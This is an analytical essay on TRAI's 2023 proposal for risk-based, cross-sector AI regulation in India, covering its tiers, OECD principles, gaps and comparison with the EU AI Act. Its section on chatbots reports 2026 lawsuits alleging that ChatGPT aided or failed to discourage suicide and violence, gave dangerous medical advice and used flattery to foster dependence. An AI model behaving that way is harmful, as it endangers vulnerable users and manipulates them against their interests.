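# TRAI's 2023 proposal for risk-based regulation of AI in India

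## Why a telecom regulator proposed AI rules for every sector

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), created by Parliament in 1997, regulates the country's telecom and broadcasting services. It also advises the government, which is free to ignore the advice. On 20 July 2023, TRAI used this advisory role to propose rules for AI across the whole economy, including banks, hospitals, schools and police work as well as phone networks. The proposal appears in *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023) ("the 2023 recommendations").

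TRAI wrote that India had an "urgent need" for a regulatory framework covering all sectors, and that duties under it should grow with risk. The law would regulate use cases, meaning particular applications of AI such as deciding who gets a loan, rather than the underlying technology. High-risk use cases that "directly impact humans" would carry "legally binding obligations", while something like a chatbot would carry far fewer. TRAI also wanted a new statutory authority to run the scheme and an advisory body of officials, industry members and academics.

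### What the government had asked

The government had asked TRAI a much narrower question than how to regulate AI in every sector. On 6 June 2019 the Department of Telecommunications (DoT) wrote to TRAI for recommendations on a single provision of the National Digital Communications Policy of 2018. The provision covered using AI and big data (very large and complex datasets) to improve quality of service, network security, reliability, and the management of spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry mobile signals. These are mostly engineering matters. For example, an operator might use AI to predict which equipment is about to fail or find where interference is ruining calls.

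TRAI took four years to answer. It held an online conference with operators and equipment suppliers on 5 and 6 August 2020, and exactly two years later it opened a formal consultation by publishing the *Consultation Paper on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2022), which contained forty questions for the public. Comments were originally due on 16 September 2022, but TRAI's consultation web page lists a final closing date of 4 November, after two extensions. Twenty-two stakeholders sent comments and one sent a counter-comment. TRAI held an open discussion online on 17 February 2023 and released its recommendations that July.

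TRAI widened the scope in its consultation paper, while acknowledging that DoT's request was mainly about telecom. Its reason at that stage was still tied to telecom. Future networks would offer other industries computing power, storage and a place to train and run AI models, so a network regulator had cause to ask what those industries needed. But some of the paper's forty questions went beyond networks. TRAI asked whether India needed a common body to check compliance with AI requirements, and whether a new law would be better than amending an existing one. It added that, judging by practice abroad, a new law seemed necessary.

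By 2023 TRAI was instead arguing that AI would affect health care, finance, transport, education and agriculture as much as telecom. In a covering letter to the Ministry of Communications, TRAI (2023) wrote that a framework for telecom "cannot be treated in isolation", and that it was therefore proposing a common one.

AI's presence in every sector is, on its own, a weak argument for regulating it, since spreadsheets are in every sector too and nobody regulates them. Later in the 2023 recommendations, TRAI argued more convincingly that many risks of AI lie outside the jurisdiction of any existing regulator. Its examples were biased algorithms, relationships between humans and machines, and existential risk from a future superintelligence. If TRAI is right, leaving AI to sector regulators such as the banking regulator and the health authorities will leave gaps that only cross-sector rules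 can fill.

The examples do not all support cross-sector regulation equally, though. No Indian regulator has superintelligence in its remit, but a biased algorithm that scores loan applicants clearly falls to whoever supervises lenders. TRAI described two sectoral measures already in place, reporting requirements for AI in the securities markets and ethical guidelines for AI in health care and medical research, but it did not show where each regulator's powers fell short. In 2021 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had suggested that existing regulators continue overseeing AI in their own fields for the time being. TRAI quoted that advice but did not follow it. It wrote in one paragraph that cross-sector regulation "could be a possible option", and in the next that there was an urgent need for it.

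Two software industry bodies, the National Association of Software and Service Companies and the Data Security Council of India, noticed early that TRAI's consultation reached beyond telecom. In their joint response, *NASSCOM & DSCI feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI)* (2022), they complained that they could not tell what some questions had to do with telecom policy. They also warned against treating networks as the main thing AI depends on, because it needs data and skilled people just as much. But they concluded that India needed a more integrated approach to AI policy than any one sector could supply, which TRAI could use to argue for rules across sectors.

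In answer to DoT's question, TRAI recommended, among other things, that DoT's security operations centre use AI tools to raise alerts about network threats. It also recommended that the government amend telegraph law and licence conditions so that TRAI could order operators to run continuous machine detection of spam and phishing messages.

### What TRAI meant by AI, and the harms it listed

Most respondents who addressed the definition of AI did not want one, at least not yet. NASSCOM and DSCI gave the most developed reason, arguing that a self-driving car and a surgical robot have so little in common that a law should instead define the specific application it regulates. They pointed to the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, where, in their view, the list of specific applications in the annexes did far more than the general definition to determine what was regulated.

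TRAI largely agreed, and offered only a working definition for its own document. It describes AI as "a set of widely different technologies" that use machine learning and modern data techniques to try to reproduce part of how people think and learn, so as to mimic how the mind solves problems and makes decisions. The loose definition does less harm here than it would in a law that regulated the technology itself, because the duties depend on what a system is for. It could still matter in borderline cases. A loan-scoring program that follows rules written by hand, without machine learning, arguably falls outside the definition, although it can turn down an applicant for the same bad reason as a machine-learning system.

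The 2023 recommendations then set out four harms as grounds for regulating.

- **Bias.** It can enter through the training data, the design of the model or the algorithm. TRAI's example was data on creditworthiness, which can carry the marks of race, gender, caste and income into decisions about who may borrow.
- **Opacity.** Designers cannot be sure how an AI system will behave, systems change as people use them, and companies often keep their algorithms secret. When such systems decide matters of housing, education or health, TRAI wrote, people lose their rights to due process and equal protection.
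- **Surveillance.** Governments can use AI to go through social media posts, messages, emails and phone calls, and to track individuals through networks of cameras. TRAI expected this to weaken privacy, free speech and freedom of assembly unless comprehensive regulation stood in the way.
- **Disinformation.** AI can produce realistic forgeries of video and audio, and can spread falsehoods automatically and in bulk.

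The list of risks is reasonable and standard for its time, but TRAI offered little evidence for it. TRAI gave no Indian case under any of the four headings and no estimate of how often the harms occur, and the mention of caste is about the only local detail. Most of what follows the list is testimony from famous people, which has little bearing on whether a bank in India should have to explain why it refused a loan. The testimony comes from Stephen Hawking on the end of the human race, the historian Yuval Noah Harari on dictatorship, and the March 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk and thousands of others called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

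### Too early to regulate?

The main dispute in the consultation was whether India should regulate AI at all yet. The Cellular Operators Association of India (COAI, 2022), which represents the mobile operators, argued for waiting because AI in telecom was so new that there was "no risk of any market failure". It said a regulator should step in only after a demonstrable failure that hurts consumers and is clearly traceable to bias in AI or data. It also argued that the risks were not specific to AI, since any digital business that handles data creates them, and that a data protection law would resolve many of them. COAI asked TRAI to delay its recommendations until the government had settled that law and a companion framework for non-personal data.

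COAI's assurance to TRAI that biased data would not be an issue in telecom is hard to take at face value, because a few paragraphs later it explained how a model picks up human prejudice from the data people select for it. It also conceded that AI might re-identify people in anonymised datasets, which is a concern for companies that hold the location records of hundreds of millions of customers.

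Reliance Jio (2022), one of the largest operators, took nearly the same position as COAI, in places using the same words. Both called it "premature to prescribe or enact legislation, which could stifle innovation". Jio is a member of COAI, so their opinions are not independent. However, Jio supported a light-touch, risk-based approach once the data laws were in place, arguing that risks differ between uses and one set of rules cannot fit them all.

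Other respondents wanted obligations to be proportionate to likely harm and regulation to be confined to high-risk applications, such as those that affect access to food, water, health care or credit. One favoured impact assessments for such systems. NASSCOM and DSCI proposed first passing the data protection law, then building a single framework for assessing risk in every sector, then checking which high-risk uses existing laws already cover, and only then writing new rules for the gaps. They thought self-regulation could help, and advised against "over-regulation in anticipation".

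Hardly anyone argued that a network-planning tool and a credit-scoring system should be treated the same way. The two sides disagreed about when to regulate and how much proof of harm a regulator needs before it acts.

TRAI argued mainly that self-regulation was not enough. It described two voluntary efforts: an ethics initiative that the engineering body IEEE launched in 2016, and the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other large companies started and which charities such as Amnesty International later joined. TRAI called industry-led efforts very important, but argued that a government cannot directly enforce a voluntary code and has trouble finding out whether companies comply, and that the public gets less assurance than it would from law. Its strongest support came from Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who told a conference in 2020 that he could think of no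 industry that had ever successfully regulated itself entirely.

These points are true of voluntary codes, and they answer the suggestion that industry guidelines might be enough. They mostly do not answer COAI and Jio, which asked TRAI to wait for a data protection law, or the few respondents who wanted laws on outcomes that would apply to every digital business. A government can enforce both kinds of law, so TRAI needed to show that they would leave serious harms unaddressed.

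TRAI's 2023 recommendations summarise the draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill of 2022 but never compare it with the four harms TRAI itself identified. Under the draft, companies would need a lawful purpose and consent (which the law would sometimes presume), and would have to keep personal data accurate and secure. Individuals could ask for information, correction and erasure. These provisions leave gaps in dealing with the four harms. A lender can hold accurate data, with consent, and still run a model that rejects one caste more often than another. Nothing in the summary requires the lender to explain the rejection. The central government could exempt its own agencies on grounds such as public order, which makes the bill a much weaker remedy for state surveillance. A fabricated news story need not contain anybody's personal data. TRAI agreed with respondents that a data protection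 law was essential, and added that no framework for responsible AI would work without one. It thereby accepted their point that the law should come first, but did not explain why the rest could not wait. Parliament passed the data protection act the month after the recommendations.

TRAI also did not directly address COAI's other condition, proof of market failure. Its remarks on opacity suggest a decent answer. Applicants who cannot see why a system rejected them will struggle to show that it treated them unfairly, so a regulator that waits for clear proof may wait a long time. TRAI instead argued that a framework was more urgent because India already delivers public services digitally on a large scale. That is a fair reason for caution, but scale alone does not show that anything has gone wrong.

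TRAI and the operators probably disagreed partly because they wrote at different times. The comment period closed on 4 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The operators called AI "nascent" a few weeks before it became front-page news. TRAI wrote its reply about eight months after the release, and noted that ChatGPT had accelerated the debate over regulation. Both sides agreed that nobody knew where the technology was heading, which COAI took as a reason not to regulate it and TRAI took as a reason to have rules ready.

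TRAI accepted that applying the same mandatory requirements to every AI system would shut out start-ups that could not meet them all, and that strict rules could hold India back amid intense international competition. It therefore tried to leave room for innovation by reserving strict duties for systems that make decisions about people, such as whether they get credit or medical care, and leaving most other uses nearly unregulated. Some experts still preferred guardrails to rigid rules, according to *Risk-based framework*, a Business Standard editorial on the recommendations.

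## How a use of AI would be classified and what duties would follow

Under TRAI's scheme, the same software could be subject to strict duties in one use and almost none in another. For example, an image-recognition program would face strict rules if police used it to pick suspects out of a crowd, but not if someone used it to sort holiday photos. Small firms would therefore have to meet requirements written for lenders and hospitals only if they built products for lending or medicine.

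A regulator would assign each use of AI to a tier based on its risk, and the tier would determine which principles of responsible AI apply.

### Three tiers

TRAI described the tiers in a single paragraph. It placed AI systems in areas such as law enforcement, education, employment, credit and health care in the high-risk tier. A company or public body would have to meet requirements before deploying one, and TRAI added that nobody should do so "without being fully sure" that the system is safe and ethical. Limited-risk uses, such as talking to a chatbot, might face lighter requirements, for example on transparency. Uses with minimal or no risk would face very few rules or none.

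TRAI wanted the regulator to consider a use's potential risks and likely impact on people, but it set no threshold for either and gave no example of a minimal-risk use. Its high-risk examples are very broad. They include AI in education and health care, which would cover timetabling software and a tool that reorders bandages, though TRAI presumably did not mean to make a school or hospital prove that either is ethical. Its wording a paragraph earlier is narrower and probably closer to what it had in mind. That paragraph demanded strict compliance from systems "involved in the outcome affecting the human beings", such as those that accept or refuse credit, and also listed facial recognition.

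### Five principles, two columns

The duties come from five principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. As TRAI set them out, they ask the following of organisations that build or use AI:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: aim for results that benefit people and the planet, such as including under-represented groups, reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
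- Human-centred values and fairness: respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, equality and labour rights, and build in safeguards such as the ability of a human to make the decision.
- Transparency and explainability: tell people when they are dealing with AI, help them understand an outcome that affects them, and give anyone it harms enough plain information about the factors and logic to challenge it.
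- Robustness, security and safety: make sure that systems work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, including under foreseeable misuse. Keep records that let an investigator trace an outcome back to the data and decisions behind it, and manage risks continuously.
- Accountability: answer for the proper working of the system and for following the other four principles, according to one's role.

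TRAI's matrix matches these principles to use cases.

| Principle of responsible AI | High-risk use cases (such as a system dealing with public health) | Low-risk use cases (such as a chatbot) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | ✓ | |
| Human-centred values and fairness | ✓ | |
| Transparency and explainability | ✓ | ✓ |
| Robustness, security and safety | ✓ | |
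| Accountability | ✓ | |

The OECD principles are too general to serve as rules. Several contain qualifiers like "appropriate to the context", and a lender could not tell from the one on inclusive growth whether it has to lend to more poor people or only avoid making inequality worse. TRAI left the principles to be defined by the new regulator it proposed, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI). The "legally binding obligations" at the centre of the proposal would therefore depend on rules that AIDAI would still have to write.

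The matrix also has only two columns, while the text has three tiers. A chatbot is the example of limited risk in the text and of low risk in the matrix. The low-risk column therefore probably stands for the limited tier, with minimal-risk uses left out because they have almost no duties. But the column could cover everything that is not high-risk, in which case the maker of a spelling checker would owe its users explanations. It is also unclear whether the transparency duty would bind anyone in the low-risk column, since TRAI used the phrase "legally binding" only for high-risk uses.

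If the duty were binding, it could require more than the light obligation TRAI's text suggests. The OECD's principle of transparency and explainability includes giving people the means to challenge an outcome, which goes well beyond telling them that they are talking to a machine.

TRAI wanted the principles to apply in six phases of a system's life: design, development, validation, deployment, monitoring and refinement. This is one of the better parts of the scheme because a check made only before launch would miss a model that goes wrong later. TRAI had observed that AI systems change with use.

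### An illustration: a loan model, a chatbot and a fault detector

The following example does not come from TRAI. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to score loan applicants and a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The phone company that carries the bank's traffic uses a third system to predict which network equipment is about to fail.

The credit-scoring model is clearly high-risk, because TRAI named the acceptance or refusal of credit as a case for strict compliance. All five principles would apply. During design, the bank would have to consider whether its data on past borrowers reflects past prejudice about caste or gender. During validation, it would test whether the model rejects some groups more often than others with similar finances, and whether it still works when many borrowers lose income at once. After deployment, the bank would tell applicants that a model had scored them,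 explain the main factors to rejected applicants in plain language, and let a human overrule the score. It would also keep records of each decision, monitor refusal rates for drift, and test the model again after every retraining. Someone at the bank would have to be accountable for these duties.

The chatbot would fall in the limited tier. The bank would have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, and perhaps explain the chatbot's answers. The matrix would not require those answers to be accurate, because accuracy belongs, if anywhere, under robustness, which is not required in this tier. If the bank later let the chatbot take loan applications and reject some during the conversation, that use would become high-risk, even though the software might barely change.

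The fault detector is probably a minimal-risk use, since it makes predictions about equipment and its users are engineers. TRAI recommended that the government encourage AI for tuning radio signals, saving energy and similar network tasks. But it also expected some of these tools to change the network themselves. A detector that can switch off a mast could cut off emergency calls if it is wrong, and it is hard to say which tier TRAI would put it in.

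### How anyone would check

TRAI wanted high-risk systems to comply before deployment but did not set out a procedure for proving compliance. The closest thing to one was accreditation, which it discussed in a separate chapter on encouraging AI adoption, mainly as a way to build trust and help buyers choose between products.

In an accreditation scheme, a standards body writes a standard, a laboratory tests products against it, and products that pass receive a certificate. Another body accredits the laboratory, which means it vouches for the laboratory's competence. TRAI suggested that the Telecom Engineering Centre, a DoT body that writes standards for telecom equipment and tests and certifies it, could accredit laboratories for AI products. Fields such as health care and cars would also need their own accreditation frameworks, which sector regulators could help to write. In the illustration,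 the bank or its supplier would send the credit model to an accredited laboratory and show the regulator the certificate before using the model.

TRAI never wrote that a high-risk use needs a certificate, though such a requirement would be a reasonable way to join the two parts of the document. Many respondents to its consultation had said that accreditation was premature, and one warned that it could create barriers for start-ups. Another suggested an optional mark, like the ISI mark that shows Indian shoppers a product meets quality and safety standards. TRAI agreed that accreditation must not obstruct innovation but did not say whether it would be optional. Optional accreditation could not serve as the check that a high-risk system has to pass.

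Laboratories would also have difficulty testing whether an AI system is fair. They can test whether a radio stays within its permitted power because the standard sets a numerical limit. A lending model's fairness depends on which measure of fairness the standard adopts and on who applies for loans at that particular bank, so a model could pass in the laboratory and still discriminate in use. TRAI seems to have been aware of this, because it wrote that independent testers need confidence that their assurance is valid "for a particular use-case". But it described certifying products, even though its scheme regulates uses.

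TRAI also suggested regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can try out products under minimal regulatory requirements. AIDAI would permit sandboxes when needed, and new centres of excellence for AI could host the experiments. Some respondents pointed out that sandboxes also help regulators see how the technology behaves and whether their rules suit it.

A sandbox could produce good evidence about the bank's credit model before a full launch, but it works by relaxing rules, and the rules for high-risk uses exist to protect people. TRAI did not say whether a lender could try an unproven model on real applicants, or what applicants could do if the model refused them unfairly. It also recommended that DoT support bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws in a company's products, and contests to break AI systems before launch. These can find security holes cheaply,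 but companies would join them voluntarily.

None of these methods could make anybody "fully sure" that a system is safe and ethical, and TRAI had written that designers "cannot be sure how AI systems will behave". Read literally, these statements together would ban every high-risk use of AI in India, even where the AI makes fewer mistakes than the loan officers or doctors it assists. TRAI cannot have meant that, since it wanted more AI in health care and farming. A workable rule would need to set an acceptable error rate, perhaps based on how well people do the same job, but TRAI proposed neither an error rate nor a comparison with people.

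### What counts as high-risk?

In its main recommendation, TRAI applied binding obligations to "high risk use cases that directly impact humans". This could mean that all uses that directly affect people are high-risk, or that the obligations cover only those high-risk uses that also directly affect people. The law firm Majmudar & Partners, in a summary for Legal 500, reworded the phrase as high-risk uses "directly affecting humans", which is just as ambiguous.

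The difference matters for systems such as AI that controls a power grid. A bad decision could black out a city, including its hospitals, but the system makes decisions about electricity, not about people. Grid control could therefore be high-risk and still not be subject to the binding duties if there are two conditions. With only one condition, the regulator could include the grid, as long as it did not require the impact to be direct.

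The document gives some support to both readings. In the paragraph on tiers, TRAI required every high-risk system to comply before deployment and mentioned no further condition. The matrix's example of high risk is a system dealing with public health, which need not make decisions about individual patients. But the words "that directly impact humans" in the recommendation seem redundant unless they narrow it. They probably do set a second condition. That would be a mistake, because a blackout can do far more damage than an unfair loan refusal.

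TRAI did not explain what "directly" means. Many banks would have a loan officer sign off on the model's score, and a bank could argue that the officer, rather than the model, directly affects the applicant. If that argument worked, a lender could avoid the binding duties by having a clerk approve whatever the model recommends. TRAI's phrase about systems "involved in the outcome" suggests that the duties would still apply, since a model can be involved in a decision without making the final choice, but the phrase does not appear in the recommendation itself.

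TRAI did not apply the scheme to ASTRA, a facial-recognition system that DoT already runs. ASTRA searches the photographs of mobile subscribers for people who have obtained SIM cards with fake identities. TRAI had named facial recognition as a use that needs strict compliance, and a false match could plausibly lead to a genuine customer losing their phone connection. Yet when TRAI praised ASTRA and recommended that DoT and the operators extend such systems to check subscribers in real time, it did not mention a risk tier or any of the five principles.

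### Who would carry the duties?

Suppose the bank in the illustration buys its credit model from a software company. The software company knows what data it trained the model on, while the bank knows who applied for a loan and what happened to them. An applicant who wants an explanation may need information from both. TRAI did not say which of them would have to provide the explanation, or which would be liable if the model discriminated.

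TRAI left the regulator to work out how to divide duties between developers and deployers, though its proposal gave some basis for an answer. Its discussion of accreditation distinguished developers, who need clear standards to build to, from deployers, who need reliable evidence that what they buy meets those standards. The OECD's wording also ties accountability to an organisation's role. The six phases suggest a split in which the software company is responsible for design and development, the bank for deployment and monitoring, and both for testing.

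The omission is most serious for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their own products. TRAI decided that these models needed no separate rules for now, because the overall framework would govern them, and that AIDAI could revisit the question. But the framework classifies uses, and a foundation model has no particular use until somebody builds a product on it. The bank might then be held responsible for a bias that it cannot fix, because the bias entered during training at a company it has never dealt with.

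### A chatbot as the low-risk example

TRAI gave a chatbot as an example of low risk. It may have meant customer-service chatbots, which it mentioned elsewhere as a way to give phone customers help around the clock, but it also discussed ChatGPT, which people can ask about anything. "Chatbot" is an odd category for a scheme based on uses, because it describes how people communicate with a program, not what they use it for.

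On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of harmful products. The states allege that the chatbot promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

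These are allegations, but TRAI's low-risk duties would do little to prevent the harms they describe. Transparency has some bearing on false claims about safety, but it does much less for a person in distress, who usually knows that ChatGPT is a machine. The principle of robustness, security and safety fits best because it covers foreseeable use and misuse, and a company can foresee that a troubled teenager will ask a chatbot about suicide. However, the matrix applies that principle only to high-risk uses.

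The matrix also exempts low-risk uses from accountability, which under the OECD's definition includes answering for compliance with the other principles. Taken literally, the matrix would therefore require a chatbot's operator to be transparent but make no one answerable if the operator was not.

TRAI could argue that a chatbot giving medical advice is a health-care use and therefore high-risk. That would be consistent with regulating uses, and it may well be right. But one conversation can move from a recipe to chest pains, and the company running the chatbot does not choose the topic. The regulator would have to classify a chatbot like this by how people are likely to use it, whatever its maker intended, and TRAI gave no guidance on how to do that.

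TRAI called the matrix "only suggestive" and wanted AIDAI to develop the framework from its own assessment, expert advice, practice abroad and public consultation. TRAI (2023) left the matrix out of its press release of the same day. The matrix's tentative status is a fair answer to complaints about individual ticks in the table, and AIDAI could easily add safety and accountability to the chatbot column. It does not resolve the problem with the words "directly impact humans", which TRAI put in its main recommendation and repeated in the press release without a similar caveat.

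## What TRAI took from other models, and the global agency it wanted

TRAI's tiers closely resemble those in the draft EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which was still under negotiation when TRAI wrote. The overlap is too close to be a coincidence, though TRAI did not say that it had copied the tiers. It described the draft in four paragraphs of a survey of foreign approaches, then set out its own tiers about fifty paragraphs later. Both schemes treat law enforcement, education, employment and credit as high-risk, require high-risk systems to comply before anyone uses them, and expect only transparency from a chatbot. TRAI's phrase "minimal or no risk" also appears in the summary of the draft in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*.

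### The EU draft as TRAI described it

Most of TRAI's account comes from an article by the management consultancy McKinsey, *What the draft European Union AI regulations mean for business*. TRAI reproduced McKinsey's chart, with credit, and followed the article's wording closely in the surrounding text. The chart divides AI systems into three categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, and limited or minimal risk. The European Commission's web page announcing the draft, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), lists four because it separates limited from minimal risk. The draft's explanatory memorandum lists three, so McKinsey's number is defensible. TRAI's own scheme also has three tiers, but it separates limited from minimal risk and has no unacceptable tier.

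Relying on McKinsey made TRAI's account of the EU draft less accurate. TRAI wrote that the draft treated "all forms of social scoring", meaning ratings of people's trustworthiness based on their behaviour or personality, as unacceptable. The European Commission's proposed text banned scoring only by or for public authorities, and only if it led to bad treatment that was in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what the person had done. TRAI also listed live biometric identification by police in public places, such as facial recognition, as unacceptable, without mentioning exceptions. The draft allowed it for finding missing children and other victims, preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and tracing suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

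A third mistake matters more for TRAI's own scheme. The draft required a "conformity assessment" before deployment, which TRAI, following McKinsey, described as an algorithmic impact assessment. An impact assessment examines what a system might do to people, while a conformity assessment has the narrower and easier task of checking whether the system meets requirements listed in the law.

In its discussion of global cooperation, TRAI seems to have described a different version of the law, writing that the Act would prohibit "emotion recognition and predictive policing". The Commission's text did not ban emotion recognition and only required its users to tell the people exposed to it. The European Parliament added such bans to its own version in June 2023, a few weeks before TRAI published, and TRAI probably took the line from that version.

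### What TRAI left out

TRAI's scheme does not ban any use of AI. A state agency could score citizens' behaviour if the system met the high-risk requirements, which is odd because TRAI had named government surveillance as one of its reasons for regulating. The principle of human-centred values might rule out the worst uses, but an agency could argue for years about what that principle means, while enforcing a ban would only require proof that the practice took place. TRAI gave no reason for leaving the bans out.

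The draft was also far more detailed than TRAI's proposal, with 85 articles and nine annexes, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021). TRAI did not need that much detail because it was advising on a law rather than drafting one, but some of it would have helped with questions that TRAI left open.

The EU's draft AI Act set out how to decide which AI systems were high-risk, while TRAI's only criteria were "potential risks" and "likely impact". Under the draft, a system was high-risk if its use was listed in an annex, if it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside testing, or if it was itself such a product, as many medical devices are. The European Commission could add uses to the list only if they fell within eight set areas and were at least as risky as those already there. In judging the risk,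 it had to consider how widely people used the system, whether the system had already done harm, whether the people affected could opt out, how vulnerable they were, and how easily the outcome could be reversed.

The EU list was also narrower where TRAI's was too broad. In education, it covered systems that can determine a person's access to education or a career, such as those that mark exams, according to Notaries of Europe's *Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). That leaves out timetabling software. But the list also covered safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, so AI that keeps a power grid safe would have been high-risk in Europe without anyone having to show that it "directly" affects people.

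Where TRAI required people to be "fully sure" of safety, the draft required the provider (the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name) to reduce risks as far as possible until the remaining risk "is judged acceptable". The provider had to test the system before launch against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Providers have a good deal of freedom to choose convenient thresholds, but a useful system can meet this standard, and an inspector can check whether the provider met it.

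The draft also gave most of the duties to the provider and lighter ones to the user, such as a bank that buys a credit model. For most uses on the list, the provider would carry out the conformity assessment itself, then enter the system in a public database. Only remote biometric identification needed an outside assessor. Letting companies assess their own systems is an obvious weakness. The Commission defended it on the grounds that AI was changing quickly and expertise in auditing it was only beginning to build up. TRAI's accredited laboratories could have provided a more independent check if TRAI had made their use compulsory, but they would have faced the same shortage of auditors.

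TRAI's summary also left out the draft's fines, which McKinsey's article lists. The maximum was €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for banned practices and for breaking the rules on data quality. Most other breaches carried up to €20 million or 4%, and misleading the authorities up to €10 million or 2%. TRAI did not propose any penalties for India, leaving its new regulator to make recommendations on enforcement. Without a penalty, a large lender would have little reason to fear a "legally binding" duty.

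TRAI took its chatbot example from the EU, whose draft only required providers to make sure that people knew they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious. TRAI's matrix instead applied the OECD's whole principle of transparency and explainability, though TRAI probably did not intend to be stricter than the EU.

### The EU law now

The EU adopted the law in 2024. It entered into force that August, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. JD Supra's *Council approves EU AI Act* describes a limited tier that still includes chatbots, along with systems that generate deepfakes, and a minimal tier that still includes spam filters and video games. The maximum fine rose to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

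The high-risk duties, the part closest to TRAI's proposal, still do not apply. Most were due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

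TRAI wanted India to adopt a framework "immediately". The EU had a detailed draft in 2021 and will need more than six years from then to impose binding duties on a credit model. India could have moved faster with a simpler law and without having to get 27 governments to agree, but it would still have needed standards for fairness, accuracy and record-keeping.

### The other models

TRAI openly took its list of principles from the OECD. The evidence for its other likely borrowings is mostly similar wording or design.

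| Model | Relevant feature | Similar element in TRAI's scheme | Did TRAI state the link? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD principles (2019) | Five principles for trustworthy AI | The same five principles in TRAI's matrix | Yes |
| Australia's AI Ethics Framework (2019) | Principles apply when AI significantly affects people, society or the environment, and at every phase of a system's life | Effect on people as the trigger for duties; six phases from design to refinement | No; the wording is very close |
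| UK policy paper (2022) | Regulates AI by its likely outcomes in a particular application | Regulation of use cases rather than technology | No; the idea was common |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (2019, revised 2020) and advisory council (2018) | Voluntary guidance for companies; outside advice to government | A "model AI Governance Framework"; a multi-stakeholder advisory body | No; TRAI credited respondents with the advisory body |
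| Saudi Data & AI Authority (2019) | One authority for both data and AI | One authority for both data and AI | No; TRAI traced the idea to its own 2022 proposal for a data council |
| NITI Aayog's approach paper (2021) | Scrutiny in proportion to the likelihood of harm; sandboxes; self-regulation where risk is low | Risk tiers; sandboxes; few or no rules for minimal risk | No, although TRAI summarised the paper |

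Among the inferred sources, the evidence is strongest for Australia. TRAI's summary of the Australian framework lists the phases of a system's life in the same six words, and the same order, that TRAI later used for India. TRAI also wrote that "these AI Ethics Principles" should apply at each phase, using the name of the Australian list although it was discussing the OECD's principles.

TRAI adapted the Australian trigger but made it narrower. In Australia, the principles apply whenever an AI system affects the environment or society, as it would by causing a blackout, or whenever its developer is unsure what it may do.

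Of these models, the UK's has the weakest link to TRAI's proposal. Both favoured regulating particular applications, but so did the EU draft, and Indian software companies had recommended that approach to TRAI in the consultation. The UK paper also rejected assigning risk levels to whole sectors, which TRAI came close to doing when it listed education and health care as high-risk. The UK left AI regulation to existing regulators, with no new law at first.

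NITI Aayog wanted existing regulators to stay in charge too. It proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology to advise them, write model guidelines and do research, but not to regulate. NITI Aayog had also published seven principles for responsible AI in India, including equality, privacy and security, and the reinforcement of positive human values. TRAI listed them but chose the OECD's five instead, arguing that many countries had adopted them. That is a reasonable argument for companies that sell abroad, but TRAI did not explain what was wrong with the Indian list. Although India is not a member of the OECD, it belongs to the G20, the group of large economies, whose AI principles come from the OECD's.

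Saudi Arabia had the only single authority over data and AI in the survey, but that authority is a poor precedent for an independent regulator because its main job is to promote AI. The objectives TRAI listed for it include getting government bodies to use more data and AI, and promoting the kingdom's image as a global leader in the field. One of its offices also writes data rules.

Almost everything else TRAI surveyed was voluntary. Australia's principles are "entirely voluntary", Singapore's framework is guidance, and the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was non-binding. The EU draft was the only proposal for binding rules across all sectors, and it was not yet in force. TRAI did not cover China, which already had binding rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. TRAI was therefore recommending a kind of law with almost no track record in the places it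 had studied, and basing compulsory duties on principles written for voluntary adoption.

That choice also affects people harmed by AI. Australia and the UK both treat the ability to contest a decision as a separate principle, and the American blueprint adds access to a human who can fix problems. The OECD includes the ability to challenge an outcome under transparency. TRAI followed the OECD and did not include handling complaints among its proposed regulator's functions, so a borrower who was refused a loan might learn the reasons but have no new body to complain to.

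### A global agency for AI

TRAI also wanted the Indian government to work with other governments and international organisations to form a global agency for AI. It would be the "primary international body" for the development, standardisation and responsible use of AI, and India would take a leading role in shaping global standards.

TRAI argued that AI products cross borders, that 5G networks would spread them faster, and that no national framework could work in isolation. It commended UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, the EU draft, and the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts that India joined as a founding member in 2020. But it found these efforts insufficient because countries still had different priorities, values and interests.

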